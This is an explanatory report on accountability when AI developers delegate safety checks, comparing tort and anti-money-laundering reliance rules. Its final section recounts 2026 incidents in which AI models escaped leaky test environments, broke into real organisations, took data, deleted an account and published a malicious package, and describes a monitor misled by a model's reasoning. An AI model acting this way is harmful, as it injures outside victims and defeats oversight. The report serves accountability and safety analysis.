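# Who answers for safety failures when AI labs rely on outside evaluators and classifiers

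## What AI developers delegate, and what it means to answer for a failure

An AI developer is a company, such as Anthropic, Google, Meta or OpenAI, that trains an AI model and decides whether to test, release or deploy it. Before a release, the developer tests whether the model could help someone build a weapon or break into a computer network, and whether it might do damage on its own. After the release, the developer screens users' requests and the model's answers. Developers do much of this work themselves and give some of it to outside organisations. A delegated check is any safety task that a developer has an outside party perform or supply.

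When an AI developer delegates safety checks, a tester may overlook a dangerous ability, a filter may let through a request it should have stopped, or a test may itself cause harm. Several companies often contribute to such a failure, and the person harmed may have no contract with any of them. Who should pay a fine, who should compensate the victim and who has to fix the problem are separate questions, and the answers depend partly on what the developer delegated.

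### Kinds of delegated check

The most familiar arrangement is for an external evaluator, an organisation outside the developer, to test a model or review the developer's safety claims. METR, a nonprofit, and the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, test models for dangerous capabilities. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of the risk that AI agents working inside those companies might act against their developers' intentions. These evaluators provide information, and a mistake in it hurts outsiders only when somebody acts on it, for instance by releasing a model that should have been withheld.

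Other firms build or run the environments where models are tested. Cybersecurity tests are often capture-the-flag exercises, in which the tester tells the model that a secret piece of text is on another machine in the network, and the model has to break in and fetch it. The network should be a simulation sealed off from real systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) names Irregular as one of the partners that create these environments and help run them. Anthropic uses these partners because they offer more varied scenarios than it could build alone. A contractor's mistake can harm outsiders before the developer has released anything, as happened when a misconfiguration in Irregular's environment let Anthropic's Claude models reach the systems of real organisations.

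An evaluator's job ends with a report, whereas a classifier vendor supplies a tool that makes a new decision on every message for as long as the product is in use. A safety classifier is a program, usually a smaller model, that scores inputs or outputs for danger so that the developer can block some of them. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes classifiers that run over Claude's inputs and outputs in real time and block prohibited activity such as malware development. Those classifiers are Anthropic's own, but other developers may get theirs from a vendor, as a hosted service or as a model to download.

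One safety check does not necessarily back up another. Anthropic gives cybersecurity evaluators models with the classifiers reduced, to measure what the underlying model can do. If the test environment leaks, the public lacks the protection those classifiers normally provide.

Finally, a developer may ask an outsider to judge its safety case, the structured argument from test results to the conclusion that a model is safe enough. METR (2026) did this for Anthropic's Sabotage Risk Report on Claude Opus 4.6, with access to an unredacted version. Buck, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, distinguishes between analysing evidence, as such reviewers do, and generating facts, as testers do. Buck thinks the skills differ enough that it is not obvious any one organisation should do both. Buck also suspects that outsiders will produce only a small part of the facts that matter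 in a risk assessment and that developers will report the rest.

If that is right, a reviewer's verdict rests largely on facts from the company under review. Readers may have even less to go on than the reviewer. Buck classes METR's review of the sabotage report as one whose conclusions rely on company information missing from the published text. When such a verdict proves wrong, outsiders will struggle to tell whether the reviewer reasoned badly or the developer supplied bad facts.

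### Independent judges and extra hands

METR appears above both as a tester and as a reviewer, so the name of an organisation is a poor guide to what it has undertaken to do. The purpose of the engagement is a better one. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, sorts outside assessments in this way. Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) distinguishes three functions:

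- Confirmation: the assessor examines the developer's own work. It may rerun the developer's tests, ask whether they measure what they should, or trace the reasoning from results to conclusions. A reviewer might ask, for example, whether a test about pathogens captures the ability to make a biological weapon or only a general knowledge of microbiology.
- Robustness: the assessor examines the same safety claims by methods of its own choosing. This includes adversarial testing, in which testers attack the model's safeguards as a malicious user would.
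- Supplementation: the developer borrows expertise or staff. A biosecurity specialist may design a test for the developer's internal use, or an outside team may add capacity during a busy period.

An assessor engaged for confirmation or robustness acts as an independent judge, and its opinion is worth having only because it might go against the developer. Regulators, customers and the public may come to rely on that opinion. An outsider engaged for supplementation is more like an extra member of the developer's staff. The developer sets the task and uses the result as part of its own assessment, and the public may never learn that an outsider was involved. It would be odd to hold both to the same standard, since a specialist who wrote forty test questions to order has not vouched for the model.

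In practice, the distinction between extra labor and independent assessment is not always clear. A contractor that builds a test environment seems to provide extra labor, yet Anthropic also credits its environment partners with providing independent assessments of its models. Classifier vendors fit neither category, since they supply a safeguard rather than assess one. A developer may, however, hire an evaluator to test a vendor's classifier, in which case it has delegated both the safeguard and the testing of it.

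The Forum's paper states that outside assessment complements internal safety work and does not replace it, which suggests that developers do not think their own work ends when they hire an evaluator. The paper also acknowledges that technical standards for evaluating the capabilities of the most advanced models do not yet exist, and that accreditation of assessors is at an early stage. Without a standard for what a careful evaluator would do, it is hard to call one careless. Developers are starting to fill this gap with their own terms. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that it had asked every organisation testing its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices, including verifying before each evaluation that the environment is sealed.

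Evaluators also have legal worries. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) summarises an October 2024 workshop where many speakers wanted legal protection for outsiders who test AI systems, as well as shared terminology.

### Four senses of answering for a failure

A regulator can penalize a company that breaks a rule, usually with a fine paid to the state, even if nobody has been harmed. Such rules tend to apply to the developer. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Yale Journal on Regulation, 2026) cites recent statutes in California and New York that require developers of the most advanced models to have safety frameworks and to report incidents.

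Damages are money that an injured person can claim from whoever is legally liable for the injury. They are usually meant to compensate the victim for the loss. In an example from the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023), a defendant who carelessly causes $3,000 of property damage may have to pay the owner $3,000. The victim doesn't need a contract with the defendant. According to an analysis in Lawfare, an online publication on law and security, a company owes the general duty of care to everyone its activities could foreseeably harm. A contract can limit that duty in certain cases but does not create it.

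Recourse is the right of a party that has paid for a harm to recover some or all of the money from another party at fault. It often rests on an indemnity, a contract term by which one side agrees to cover the other's losses, but legislation can also provide for it. Under the EU's new product liability directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, a business that has compensated an injured person may pursue other businesses liable for the same damage, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* (2024). Recourse determines which company bears the cost once the victim has been paid.

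Answering for a failure also includes the duty to disclose and repair, which means telling the victims and the authorities what happened, helping to restore what was damaged and removing the fault. A company can accept this duty without admitting legal blame. After the incidents in Irregular's environment, Anthropic notified the affected organisations and wrote that it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone", although it also listed precautions that both it and its partner could have taken.

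An invented case shows how much these can differ. A developer, Alder, hires an evaluator, Birch, to test a new model's hacking skills. Birch runs the test on an imitation network built by a contractor, Cedar. A classifier from a vendor, Dogwood, monitors the model's actions and is meant to halt any run that goes outside the network. A Cedar engineer leaves an internet connection open, Birch skips the check that would have revealed it, and the classifier misses the escape. The model gets into a real clinic's control system and switches off the refrigerators, spoiling $400,000 worth of vaccines.

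Alder reports the incident three weeks after the legal deadline, and the regulator fines Alder for the delay. The clinic sues Birch, proves that a competent tester would have checked the connection, and wins $400,000. Birch recovers the whole sum from Cedar, which had guaranteed a sealed network in their contract. Dogwood pays nothing, but its service agreement requires it to correct the classifier and warn other customers who use the same version. Small changes in the facts would change who bears the loss. If Cedar were bankrupt, for instance, Birch would still have a right to recover the money from Cedar but would collect nothing.

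### The basic liability concepts

The clinic's claim against Birch is for negligence, a failure to take reasonable care. Negligence is part of tort law, which deals with wrongful injury. According to the Congressional Research Service, a claimant ordinarily has to prove that the defendant owed them a duty, that the defendant breached it, that the claimant suffered an injury of a kind the law recognises, and that the breach caused the injury. To prove causation, the claimant must show that the injury would not have happened without the breach and that the connection between them is direct enough, which typically means that the defendant could have anticipated the harm. Courts are more reluctant to compensate purely financial loss, so a courier firm that lost a day's business because the clinic had to close would probably get nothing. Ramakrishnan finds that ordinary negligence is the only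 form of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing US law.

Strict liability makes a party pay however careful it was. Under product liability, the most prominent example, a person injured by a defective product must prove the defect, the injury and the link between them, but not that the seller was careless. One justification is that a business can often bear or insure against the loss more easily than the injured person can. If strict liability applied to Alder's testing, the clinic could collect from Alder without showing that anyone had made a mistake.

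When more than one party is liable for the same harm, joint and several liability allows the victim to collect the full amount from any one of them. If the clinic had won against both Birch and Cedar, it could have demanded all $400,000 from whichever had the money, and the one that paid would then have sought the other's share through recourse. This shifts the risk that one wrongdoer is bankrupt from the victim to the other wrongdoers.

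A developer may choose its contractor carefully, and the contractor may still be careless. In *Woodland v Essex County Council*, the UK Supreme Court considered the case of a ten-year-old who suffered a brain injury in a school swimming lesson run by a contractor. Employers are generally liable for what their employees do in the course of their work, but Sumption (2013) explained in that decision that this rule has never extended to truly independent contractors. A non-delegable duty, which is a legal duty whose holder stays liable even if a carefully chosen contractor caused the breach, can fill this gap.

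Car brakes provide an example. Ramona Rath had her brakes overhauled, and three months later they failed and she hit the car in front. The mechanic had installed a hose badly, and she had no way of noticing. In *Maloney v. Rath*, Chief Justice Traynor (1968) declined to make motorists strictly liable for brake failure, but he held that the duty to take reasonable care of the brakes was non-delegable, so the mechanic's negligence was no defence for Rath. Unlike strict liability, this rule requires that somebody was careless. Traynor's reasons were practical. The owner benefits from the car, selects the mechanic, and can insist on one who is able to pay and demand an indemnity. In another brake case, the Supreme Court of California said that an owner who wants to escape liability must show both that the owner was careful and that no contractor hired to inspect or repair the brakes was negligent.

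If Alder's duty to test safely were non-delegable, the clinic could sue Alder for Birch's carelessness, and Alder could then seek reimbursement from Birch. English judges accepted both claims long ago. Sumption quotes Lord Blackburn, who held in 1881 that a party may agree an indemnity with its contractor but remains liable to the people injured.

Whether a court would find such a duty in Alder's case is uncertain. Sumption acknowledged that English law has no single theory of when non-delegable duties arise. One group of cases involves unusually hazardous work. Another involves an existing relationship that obliges one side to protect the other, such as that between a school and its pupils. The clinic had no such relationship with Alder. Sumption added that the same applies where a statute requires a party to perform some function and that party entrusts the work to someone else. Whether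 a developer's duty to test is non-delegable may therefore depend largely on how legislators word it.

Financial law offers a useful comparison. Financial firms have a legal duty, called customer due diligence, to establish who a customer is, who owns the customer and what the account is for, and to keep monitoring the relationship. Banks sometimes leave part of this work to others, so legislators have had to decide who is responsible when someone else gets a required check wrong.

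## How financial regulation divides responsibility for customer checks

Financial firms check their customers to prevent money laundering and terrorist financing. One person may use a bank, a mortgage lender and a stockbroker, and each must verify that person's identity. If one firm can rely on another's checks, it saves money and the customer does not have to submit the same documents again. Firms also hire contractors to do some of the checks.

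Legislators in the European Union and the United Kingdom allow both arrangements, but the firm that takes on the customer remains responsible for the check. US regulators usually apply the same rule, but they make an exception for a bank that reasonably relies on another regulated institution and has the right paperwork.

### The international standard

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is an intergovernmental body whose recommendations governments write into their own laws. Its *Recommendation 17*, as reproduced by its Caribbean counterpart (CFATF), lets countries allow a financial institution to rely on a third party for three elements of customer due diligence: the customer's identity, the identity of the beneficial owner (the person who ultimately owns or controls the customer), and the purpose of the relationship. The permission does not cover ongoing monitoring, which a bank would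 struggle to leave to another bank anyway because the payments go through its own accounts.

An institution that relies on a third party's customer check must immediately obtain the information from that check and take steps to ensure that the third party will supply copies of the underlying documents on request. It must also satisfy itself that the third party is supervised and has procedures for due diligence and record-keeping. Governments should consider how risky a country is before they let institutions rely on firms based there. Some of these requirements are lighter when both firms belong to the same financial group, provided that the group applies common standards and an authority supervises them at group level.

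An institution that meets all of the conditions may rely on the third party, but it remains ultimately responsible for the check. If the third party accepted an obviously forged passport, the institution is still responsible, even if it can show that it chose a reputable bank and filed every document.

FATF's Recommendation 17 covers reliance on another firm but not outsourcing, and the interpretive note distinguishes the two. The firm relied on has its own due diligence duties, which a supervisor enforces. It usually has an independent relationship with the customer and applies its own procedures. A contractor applies the institution's procedures on the institution's behalf, and the institution controls how well it does so.

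Suppose a brokerage opens an account for a longtime customer of a bank. If the brokerage uses the result of the bank's identity check, that is reliance. If it pays a company to inspect the passport she uploads, and tells the company which documents to accept, that is outsourcing.

The distinction affects who else could answer for a mistake. The bank had its own legal duty to identify the woman, so a supervisor could penalise it for getting her identity wrong. The document-checking company may have no such duty. If the brokerage could pass its responsibility to the company by contract, the supervisor might have nobody to penalise.

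### Outsourcing under the EU regulation

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1624* (2024) will bind firms directly from July 2027, whereas each member state implemented the previous directive in its own way. It covers banks and many other businesses, including crypto-asset companies, estate agents and, for some transactions, lawyers.

Under Article 18, a firm that outsources a task must notify its supervisor and make sure the contractor is qualified before the work starts. The firm and the contractor need a written agreement, and the contractor and any subcontractors must apply the firm's own policies and procedures. The firm must then inspect the work at regular intervals that depend on how critical the task is.

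For the purposes of the task, the contractor counts as part of the firm. The firm remains fully liable for anything the contractor does or fails to do in connection with the task. Notifying the supervisor does not change this. According to one of the regulation's recitals (the explanatory paragraphs at the start of an EU law), notification does not imply that the supervisor has accepted the arrangement.

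The firm must also show its supervisor that it understands how and why the contractor does its work, and that the work reduces the particular risks the firm faces. A bank that uses a contractor to identify customers by video call, for instance, should know what the contractor's staff look for and why that is enough for the bank's own customers. A bank would therefore find it hard to use a contractor that kept its methods secret from clients, however accurate its checks were.

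Article 18 also lists six kinds of task that a firm may never outsource:

- proposing and approving the firm's overall assessment of its money-laundering risks
- approving its internal policies, procedures and controls
- deciding what risk profile to give a customer
- deciding whether to take on a customer or carry out a one-off transaction
- reporting suspicious activity, or transactions above certain thresholds, to the national financial intelligence unit
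- approving the criteria for detecting suspicious or unusual transactions

The tasks a bank can't hand to a contractor are mostly decisions, though a contractor can gather the facts for them. A contractor may collect documents, compare photographs and search databases, but the bank has to decide whether to accept the customer. A contractor may also run a system that looks for suspicious payments, as long as the bank has approved what the system looks for.

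The regulation makes two exceptions. First, a firm may outsource its reports to another regulated firm in the same group and member state. The second exception is for investment funds that have no legal personality or consist only of a board of directors, and so may have no staff to assess a customer. If such a fund has delegated the handling of subscriptions and the collection of investors' money, it may outsource decisions about individual customers and its reporting, but only after the supervisor has approved the arrangement.

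A contractor that anti-money-laundering law does not cover owes the firm only what it promised in the contract. According to the regulation's recitals, this is why the firm keeps full responsibility. If a supervisor discovered a careless check, it would act against the firm, which could then pursue the contractor if their contract allowed it. If the contract set a low limit on the contractor's liability, the firm would bear most of the cost of the contractor's mistakes.

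### Reliance in the EU and the UK

Articles 48 to 50 of the EU regulation cover reliance. A firm may rely only on another firm that has due diligence and record-keeping duties under the regulation, or equivalent duties abroad, and is under comparable supervision. It may do so only for the three elements in FATF's recommendation. The regulation lists nine due diligence measures in all, and the firm must carry out the other six itself or through a contractor. Those six include checking whether the customer is under sanctions, finding out whether the customer holds a prominent public office, and monitoring the account.

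The relying firm must obtain the necessary information from the other firm and make sure it can get copies of the supporting documents within five working days of asking. The two firms must set out the terms in a written agreement, or in an internal procedure if they belong to the same group. If a firm can't complete its due diligence, for instance because the other firm never sends the information, it must not open the account.

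The relying firm has the ultimate responsibility, but the firm it relies on still has its own duties, including to retain records and report suspicious transactions. Both firms may therefore be in breach over the same customer, one for making a bad check and the other for relying on it. The regulation leaves some of the detail to the EU's new Anti-Money Laundering Authority, which has until 10 July 2027 to issue guidelines on each firm's roles and responsibilities.

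The UK already has a similar rule in regulation 39 of the *Money Laundering, Terrorist Financing and Transfer of Funds* (2017) regulations. A firm that relies on a third party "remains liable for any failure to apply such measures". The firm must immediately obtain the information needed to identify the customer, any beneficial owner and anyone acting for the customer. It must also arrange for the third party to keep copies of the documents and supply them immediately on request. Since 30 June 2026, the rule has barred reliance on firms in countries for which FATF has issued a call for action, with an exception for certain branches and subsidiaries.

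A UK firm may also use an agent or a contractor for customer checks, but only if their arrangement provides for the firm to remain liable. A contract that tried to transfer the liability would be ineffective against the supervisor, and the firm would also have failed to meet the condition for using the contractor.

Regulation 17 of the UK's 2007 regulations, headed *Reliance*, also left the relying firm liable. It required the other party to consent to being relied on, whereas the current 2017 rule requires a fuller arrangement about documents. The 2007 version also let a firm rely on someone it had reasonable grounds to believe was eligible, so an honest mistake about the other party's status did not make the reliance improper. The 2017 rule has no such wording.

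HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, supervises some of the businesses that have to follow these regulations. In *Reliance arrangements*, its guidance for inspectors, HMRC warns that a business may say it "relied" on somebody else when it only assumed they were doing the checks. In one of HMRC's invented examples, an estate agent is selling a property for a company. A conveyancer, who handles the legal side of the sale, mentions having checked the company's beneficial owners, and the estate agent decides that no further checks are necessary. Estate agents may rely on conveyancers, but this one never agreed to share the results, so there was no reliance arrangement and the estate agent has failed to carry out due diligence.

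In another of HMRC's cases, two companies in the same group serve the same clients, and one has an agreement to rely on the other's checks. When an inspector asks the relying company about a client, it gets the records from its sister company and sends them the next day. The inspector finds that the checks were satisfactory. The agreement spared the relying company from checking the client again, but it would still have been liable if the records had shown a bad check.

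### Tools that a firm buys

Buying software is the nearest equivalent in banking to downloading a safety classifier, and it does not count as outsourcing under the EU regulation. The recitals exclude third-party software, access to databases and screening services, provided that the supplier does not perform the legal requirement itself. A bank that searches a sanctions database is carrying out its own check with a tool it bought. It does not need to notify its supervisor under Article 18, but it also cannot cite a contractor's conduct to explain a failure.

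The line between outsourcing and using a screening service varies by jurisdiction. HMRC describes an art dealer who enters customers' names, addresses and document numbers into an online platform. The platform searches sources such as the electoral roll and sanctions lists, then returns a report with matches and warnings. HMRC treats the platform's owner as an outsourcing company. Under the EU wording, the same platform might be only a screening service, because the dealer still decides what to make of the report. The dealer is responsible for any failings in either case.

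US bank regulators take a similar view of digital certificates, which are electronic credentials used to prove a person's identity. FinCEN, the part of the US Treasury that administers the anti-money-laundering rules, published its *FAQs* in 2005 with the staff of several other agencies. The *FAQs* allow a bank to use a third party's certificate as one of its methods for verifying a customer, but the bank must itself ensure that the third party authenticates people as carefully as the bank would.

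A legislator's label for a tool therefore affects formalities such as notices, written agreements and inspections, but it does not relieve the buyer of responsibility under any of these rules. If fifty banks use one supplier's faulty database, each must answer to its own supervisor for the customers it missed, while the supplier's liability depends on its contract with each bank.

### When a US bank is excused

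The US rule is narrower than the European ones. It requires a bank to have a written customer identification program. Under this program, the bank collects a customer's name, address, identification number and, for an individual, date of birth, then verifies enough of this to form a reasonable belief that it knows the customer's true identity.

The current text is in eCFR's *Customer identification program requirements for banks*, part of the online edition of US federal regulations. Under paragraph (a)(6), a bank may rely on another financial institution to perform any part of the program for a customer they share, on three conditions:

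- The reliance is reasonable under the circumstances.
- The other institution has to maintain an anti-money-laundering program and is regulated by one of the federal financial regulators.
- The other institution has signed a contract that requires it to certify every year that it has implemented its program and that it, or its agent, will perform the specified parts of the bank's program.

The rule does not state who is responsible if the other institution gets the check wrong, but the Treasury Department and the bank regulators addressed this in the preamble, the official explanation published with the rule in 2003. They wrote that the bank "will not be held responsible" for the other institution's failure if it can show that its reliance was reasonable and that it obtained the required contract and certifications. Otherwise, the bank remains solely responsible for identifying the customer.

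In Europe, a firm that meets certain conditions may use someone else's customer check. In the US, a bank that meets the conditions is also excused if the check was bad. This is the kind of safe harbour that some people propose for AI developers, but it is hard to reconcile with FATF's position that ultimate responsibility stays with the relying institution.

The US regulators were responding to banks and other commenters, who had objected that a customer might have a credit card, a mortgage and a brokerage account with three companies in the same group. They thought identifying that customer three times was unnecessary, and they wanted to avoid the cost of keeping duplicate records. The EU's legislators also wanted to avoid repeated identification, but they gave banks less relief. A European bank that relies on another institution's check saves the work of making it but still carries the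 risk that it was wrong, so a cautious bank may look at the documents again. A US bank that meets the conditions has less reason to do so, which makes reliance cheaper but also makes one institution's mistake more likely to pass unnoticed to the next.

The requirement of reasonableness limits this danger somewhat. In 2005, FinCEN and the other agencies answered a question about a bank that wants to use an identity check another institution made before that institution was subject to an identification rule. The bank would need more than a signed certificate to show that using the check was reasonable. It could, for example, review the procedures the other institution followed at the time.

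The excuse does not apply when the bank uses an agent. A bank may have a car dealer or mortgage broker verify a borrower's identity on its behalf, but under the preamble the bank remains ultimately responsible for what the agent does. The same organisation can be treated either as an agent or as an institution the bank relies on, even if its employees check identity in exactly the same way. FinCEN gives the example of a credit card that two banks offer jointly, where one bank issues the card and the other acts as its agent. If the agent bank simply performs the identity checks for the issuer, the issuer is responsible for the agent's mistakes. The issuer could instead rely on the agent bank under paragraph (a)(6) if the cardholder is a customer of both banks and the other conditions hold.

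According to the preamble, other laws let the US bank agencies regulate and examine services that contractors perform for federally regulated banks. The credit union regulator had no such power over contractors, so it planned to put more of the burden of inspection on credit unions. Each would have to document that its service providers fully complied with the rule and with the credit union's own identification program.

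Examiners follow the same division today. FFIEC's *Customer Identification Program* (2021), part of the manual that US bank examiners use, lists the three conditions for reliance and treats the use of agents and service providers separately. A bank that uses an agent or service provider is ultimately responsible, and examiners should check whether it has procedures to monitor the third party and ensure adequate performance. The manual's passage on reliance does not repeat the assurance from 2003, so a bank that wants to be excused would have to cite the preamble, which explains the rule but is not part of its text.

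The protection also covers only the identification program, so the bank keeps its other duties, such as reporting suspicious activity. Within the program, the bank is protected only for the parts it left to the other institution. If it relied on that institution only to verify a customer's identity, it still has to keep its own records and notify the customer that it is asking for identifying information.

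### Two decades of temporary relief for brokers

The identification rule for US stockbrokers has a similar reliance provision. When a client comes to a broker through an investment adviser, the adviser may know the client far better than the broker does. But the broker could not rely on the adviser, because advisers have not been subject to a rule requiring an anti-money-laundering program.

In February 2004, staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates both professions, said they would not recommend enforcement action against a broker that treated a registered adviser as if it were already subject to such a rule. The relief was supposed to end after a year, or sooner if a rule for advisers took effect. No rule took effect, and the staff kept renewing the relief. In 2016 they added conditions and extended it to checks on the beneficial owners of companies.

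The SEC staff letter *No-Action Relief Under Broker-Dealer Customer Identification Program Rule* (3 December 2025) extends the relief for the thirteenth time, to 1 January 2028, the date on which a FinCEN rule for certain advisers is now due to take effect. FinCEN had finally issued that rule in August 2024 with an effective date of 1 January 2026, but the Treasury postponed it in August 2025.

The relief weakens the reasoning behind the US exception. Excusing a bank is easier to justify when the institution it relied on must maintain its own program and can be penalised for neglecting it. Registered advisers answer to the SEC in other respects, but they have not had this duty, which is one of the rule's central requirements. For more than twenty years, brokers have still had some protection when relying on them.

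A broker has less security under the letter than a bank has under the 2003 preamble, because in the letter the staff state their position on enforcement and do not claim to settle any legal question. The staff may withdraw or change the letter, and it applies only to the facts and conditions in the earlier letters.

### One missed customer under three sets of rules

An invented case illustrates the differences. A man calling himself Daniel Brandt opens an account at Elm Bank. He is already a customer of Fir Bank, where a clerk accepted a passport with a visibly altered date of birth. Elm relies on Fir's check. It has a written agreement with Fir, receives Brandt's details at once and can promptly obtain copies of his documents on request. Fir has certified its program within the past year, and Elm has no reason to doubt Fir's work. Brandt's name turns out to be false, and he has moved €900,000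 from a fraud through his Elm account.

Under the EU regulation, Elm has failed to verify its customer's identity. Its agreement with Fir shows that it was entitled to use Fir's check, but Elm remains ultimately responsible, and its supervisor can act against it. Fir had its own duty to identify Brandt, so its supervisor can act against Fir as well.

The result in the UK is much the same. Elm remains liable for the failure to verify Brandt's identity, even though the clerk who made the mistake worked for another bank. If Elm had no agreement with Fir and had assumed that an existing Fir customer must be genuine, it would, like HMRC's estate agent, have failed to carry out the check at all.

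In the US, Elm would probably be excused because it shared the customer with Fir, had the contract and the certificate, and seems to have relied on Fir reasonably. The regulators could still examine how Fir identified Brandt as its own customer. Without Fir's latest certificate, however, Elm would be solely responsible for failing to identify Brandt. And if Elm had known that Fir's clerks often accepted altered documents, it would struggle to show that relying on them was reasonable.

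Whether anyone broke the rule also depends on the quality of the forgery. According to the 2003 preamble, a US bank can generally accept a government-issued document without establishing that it was validly issued, but it must take obvious signs of fraud into account. If the alteration had been invisible, the clerk might have done everything the rule required, and Elm and Fir would then have taken on a criminal without either of them breaking it.

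Suppose Elm had never dealt with Fir and had instead hired a contractor, Gorse, to inspect passports under Elm's instructions. If Gorse's employee had missed the altered date, Elm would be responsible in all three places. The US exception would not apply, because Gorse was acting for Elm and was not a regulated institution with Brandt as its own customer.

Elm is also solely responsible for the account once it is open. Suppose large payments arrive from strangers every few days and Brandt withdraws the money within hours, but nobody at Elm looks into it. Fir checked only who Brandt was when he became a customer. Elm had a duty to monitor the account and report suspicious payments, so even a US bank with perfect paperwork could be penalised for neglecting those duties.

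## The 2026 testing incidents at a shared outside evaluator

Irregular, a security company based in Tel Aviv, tests AI models for hacking ability before their developers release them. In 2026, models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI broke into the systems of real organisations during tests that Irregular built. The tests should have run on simulated networks, but the test machines were connected to the internet.

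Nobody at Irregular or the developers realised this until late July, about six months after the first known break-in. Both sides could have prevented the incidents, and their published accounts differ on what went wrong.

### The test with the unlucky name

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* concentrates on one scenario, in which the model had to help a malicious employee of a medium-sized company access sensitive data without permission. Its instructions gave the company's name, which Irregular's engineers had made up, and the addresses inside Irregular's network where it should find the target. The engineers usually check that an invented name doesn't belong to a real company or website, but this time they missed a little-known site whose address matched the name.

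In most runs the model stayed inside the simulation, but in a handful it came across the real site and attacked that instead. The site lacked several common protections, and Irregular thinks most leading models could easily have broken into it.

Before a release, Irregular typically has about 48 to 72 hours to run thousands of simulations on the new model and at least one other for comparison. The break-ins usually came late in a run, often after hundreds of steps. A small team can't read thousands of transcripts that long in three days, so it needs software to pick out the bad ones. Irregular says existing monitoring tools do this poorly because a hacking test is full of suspicious activity by design, and the tools flag most of it.

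### How the incidents came to light

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from one of its own tests and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The news prompted Anthropic to search its records for similar incidents, starting on 23 July. It found suspicious transcripts that day and stopped all its hacking tests. By the next day it had identified three incidents, all connected with Irregular's environment. On 27 July it notified Irregular and tried to contact the three organisations affected. The two it reached had not noticed anything. Anthropic published its account on 30 July.

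Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July that OpenAI's models had been involved in a similar incident, and OpenAI (2026) announced it on 4 August. Meta confirmed an incident the same week. ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of ‘misconfigurations’* (2026) quotes an Irregular spokesperson calling it the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed.

Google took much longer to confirm its incidents. Its Gemini models had broken into three companies' systems in May, but Google confirmed this only on 18 September, after the Wall Street Journal reported it. Irregular was running those tests too, and its spokesperson confirmed that the same security issues were responsible, as Sabin reported in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (2026). Google had known since the end of July but judged that it did not need to tell the public, according to The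 Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026). A Google vice president said her team had contacted the affected organisations.

The public heard about one supplier's problem in four announcements over seven weeks. Constantin (2026) argues in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* that this made the problem look like a series of separate escapes. Separate escapes would suggest something about what the models can do, but the cause was one badly configured test environment, which is a problem of supplier management.

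Irregular says it notified all the relevant developers in late July. In Anthropic's case, the developer warned Irregular. Irregular has written that it identified the open connection in its own review, but according to Anthropic, neither company knew about it until Anthropic searched its transcripts. The other three developers seem to have learned of their incidents only because Anthropic, a fellow customer, had done that search.

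### The damage

Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet and found six that had led to break-ins. In four of the six, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the organisation whose name Irregular had accidentally used. Anthropic initially reported that the model had taken credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of data. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on 9 September, reported that in the most aggressive run the model had also downloaded all the users' email addresses, read private chats and deleted an account.

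In the second incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library most programmers use to install Python software. PyPI's own security removed it less than an hour later, but fifteen systems had already run it. One of those systems belonged to a security company, and the model used what it obtained there to enter the company's database. In the third incident, an unreleased research model broke into one company's systems and stopped when it recognised that the company was real.

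Anthropic found a fourth incident in August, while assembling transcripts for METR's review of the first three. It came across a batch that its earlier search had missed. In one of those transcripts, from January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had taken control of a stranger's machine and read one person's private information. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found the same four incidents, which spanned seven runs, and nothing else as serious.

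The other developers have published much less. OpenAI's model exploited the real website that shared the fictional company's name. Irregular had found no effect beyond that site's data, but its audit was still under way. *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026) reports that Google's model retrieved no information from the systems it entered. Meta confirmed that its model exploited a weakness in a company it did not name. The Information, a technology news site, reported that the model had also altered the company's internal systems, but Meta had not confirmed this or released a full report when ComplexDiscovery published *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence*.

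Some of these break-ins probably hit the same victim. Irregular wrote that models from several customers had targeted the matching domain. Opus 4.7 found user accounts on the site that earlier intruders seemed to have created, and Anthropic suspects those intruders were other AI models. The site's owner might therefore be unable to tell which developer's model caused which damage, which would complicate any claim for compensation.

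Irregular also stated that it had no evidence of a breach of any customer's systems or data. Its customers are the AI developers, so this statement doesn't cover the organisations that the models attacked.

### Who failed to do what

The open internet connection was the most basic failure. In Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026), Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy describes preventing models from getting online during a test as a matter of "basic control measures". The test environment was Irregular's, so Irregular was best placed to notice the connection. But Anthropic told Claude in its prompt that it had no internet access, and Anthropic had not verified this either.

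The false statement also made things worse, because a model told it is offline has some reason to treat every system it can reach as part of the exercise. Anthropic acknowledged that Claude might have behaved differently if told in the prompt that it was online.

Anthropic listed other precautions that it or Irregular could have taken, including checking every route to the internet before the tests, watching the logs live and reading more transcripts afterwards. On 31 August, Anthropic conceded that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment, which it had trusted Irregular to get right. Anthropic had spent the spring tightening its own security, but it wrote that this work had missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". It usually ran automated reviews on only a sample of the transcripts, after the tests were over.

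More monitoring might not have been enough without better tools. One of Anthropic's existing monitors, run over the Mythos 5 transcript, flagged only about 1% of the model's actions. The model's written reasoning repeatedly described its surroundings as simulated, and the monitor, itself an AI model, treated that as true. When Anthropic removed the reasoning from the transcript, the same monitor flagged about half of the actions. Anthropic's newer monitors, which can block an action before it happens, caught the behaviour reliably.

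Irregular alone made the mistake of choosing the company name. But that mistake would have been harmless on a sealed network, and it accounts for only one of Anthropic's four incidents.

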